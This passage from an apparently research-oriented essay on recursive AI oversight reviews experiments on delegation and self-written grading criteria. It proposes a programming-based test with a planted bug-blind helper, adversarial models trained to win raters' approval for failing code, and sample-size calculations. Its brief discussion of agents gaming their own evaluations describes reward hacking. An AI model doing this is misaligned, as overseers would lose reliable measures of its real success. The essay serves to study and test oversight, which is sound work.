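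Because the same model writes the criteria, does the work and grades it, training could easily make the criteria more lenient without improving the work. Lyu and colleagues guard against this by training the criteria-writing separately, on verified outcomes. They run several attempts at the same subtask, check which succeed, and reward the agent for criteria that score the successes above the failures by a set margin.

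On a set of text-based coordination tasks, this outside check raised the success rate from 51.1% with untrained criteria to 60.3% with criteria trained on verified outcomes. The method of Gandhi and colleagues, whose labels the criteria's scores replaced, succeeded 51.9% of the time. On a crafting game, Lyu and colleagues also tried rewarding criteria for spreading the scores further apart, which needs no verification. Adding this reward to the training on verified outcomes lowered the success rate from 74.8% to 65.8%.

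The check needed to cover only part of the work. The full system, which also rewards agents for delegating substantial parts of a task, succeeded more often on the coordination tasks than the earlier method did, with about 36,000 calls to an outside judge model during training instead of 148,000. So a modest amount of outside evidence used to keep the evaluator accurate may help more than a larger amount used to grade every piece of work. That would help recursive oversight, provided developers can still get such evidence at the higher levels.

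The crafting game also shows that performance at one depth can poorly predict performance at another. A task's difficulty depends on how many stages its recipe has, and the agents trained only on medium recipes. The full system succeeded on 99.1% of easy tasks, 97.8% of medium ones, 78.9% of hard ones and 6.1% of the hardest. Part of the drop may be due to fixed limits of 20 steps per agent and a delegation depth of three.

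These results come from one small model in two artificial environments, and no humans did any of the judging. Lyu and colleagues also warn that an agent could still game its own evaluations, so that its scores drift away from real success, especially where verification is sparse or noisy.

### Designing an adequate test

Each of these experiments has something that the others lack, as the table shows.

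| Experiment | What got deeper | Source of ground truth | Were later helpers trained on assisted judgements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Layers of decomposition, together with rounds of training | Known answers, including correct answers to the most basic questions during training | Yes, but a program took the human's place |
| Wu and colleagues | Layers of summaries, with some rounds of training | People who had read the whole book, for the final evaluation | Yes, in the version trained on all layers |
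| Wen and colleagues | Turns of critique | Answer keys | No |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Steps in a chain of models | Correct chess solutions | No raters, but later supervisors learned from earlier ones' labels |
| Lyu and colleagues | Layers of delegation | Programs, and a judge model for some subtasks | No raters, but the agent learned from its own scores |

An adequate test would combine the rounds of training and the real raters of the book experiment with ground truth at every level. Programming would be a suitable task, because researchers can write tests for a program and hide them from the raters and the models. As in sandwiching, the raters should be less skilled than the people who wrote the tests. The test could go like this:

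1. **Build the chain.** Train A(1) on unaided judgements, A(2) on judgements assisted by A(1), and so on to at least A(4). The programs get longer at each level, so that raters can check less of the work themselves. Use the hidden tests only to measure how often the raters are right, never for training.
2. **Plant an error in one helper.** Build a second chain that is identical except that its A(1) has learned to overlook one kind of bug, such as a loop that stops one item too early. Count how often raters miss this bug at each later level of both chains.
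3. **Change the family.** Repeat both chains with helpers from a different developer's model. If the planted error travels further when all the models are related, the difference is a measure of what relatedness costs.
4. **Attack every level afresh.** At each level, train a separate model to win the raters' approval for programs that fail the hidden tests. It has to train against that level's helper, because a model that has learned to exploit A(1)'s weaknesses may pose no threat to raters who work with A(3).

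Researchers should assign raters to levels at random. If the same people moved up through the levels, their growing experience could hide a decline in the quality of the assistance. An unassisted group should also judge a sample at every level, so that the researchers can tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from harder programs or worse assistance.

Whether raters reject a program for the right reason also matters. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), data scientists checked errors that AI judges had flagged in the work of other AI agents. They agreed with the best judge on an error's location in 88% of cases, but with its explanation in only 65%. A model trained on such verdicts could learn the right answers along with a wrong standard that it applies later. The study covers only transcripts in which a judge had flagged something, which kept the work manageable but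 left out the errors that every judge missed. A test of recursive oversight would have to include outputs that no helper had flagged.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) already provides some suitable material. It contains solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science and programming, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. One of its datasets has more than 1,200 arguments about whether a program is correct. Some of these reach the right verdict but name the wrong bug, so researchers could use them to test whether a judge at the next level notices the mistake.

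The planted error has to be large, or it will become too small to detect before researchers can tell whether it is growing or shrinking. Suppose raters at level two miss a bug 20% of the time with the ordinary helper and 40% with the altered one. If half of the difference carries over from each level to the next, the difference shrinks to 10 points at level three and 5 at level four. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 programs with the bug per chain at level two, 290 at level three and 1,100 at level four.

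Showing that a chain is reliable takes more trials than tracing one error through it. Suppose a developer wants a chain of ten levels to fail less than 5% of the time, and the levels fail independently with probability p each. The whole chain then works with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, so p has to be below

1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.51%

If a level with this failure rate goes through n trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% at 585 trials, so a developer needs 585 trials without a failure at each level, or 5,850 altogether, to be 95% confident that the level's failure rate is low enough. If one trial fails, the number for that level rises to about 930. In a chain of four levels, each level may fail up to 1.27% of the time, so 234 trials per level without a failure are enough.

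A trial of the recursion has to be a complete round of training with new judgements, and 585 of those per level would be extremely expensive. Collecting 585 verdicts, each on one program, looks manageable, but verdicts made with the same helper are not independent trials, because they all depend on what that helper learned in training. They can show that this particular A(3) gives good help, but not that the procedure reliably produces a good A(3).

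Testing whole chains would take 590 rounds of training instead of 5,850. If 59 chains of ten levels all worked, a developer could be 95% confident that such chains fail less than 5% of the time, without assuming that the levels fail independently. If one chain failed, the developer would need 93 chains in total to reach the same conclusion. Even so, this would be practical only with small models, and the developer would then have to find out whether the same failure rates hold for large ones.
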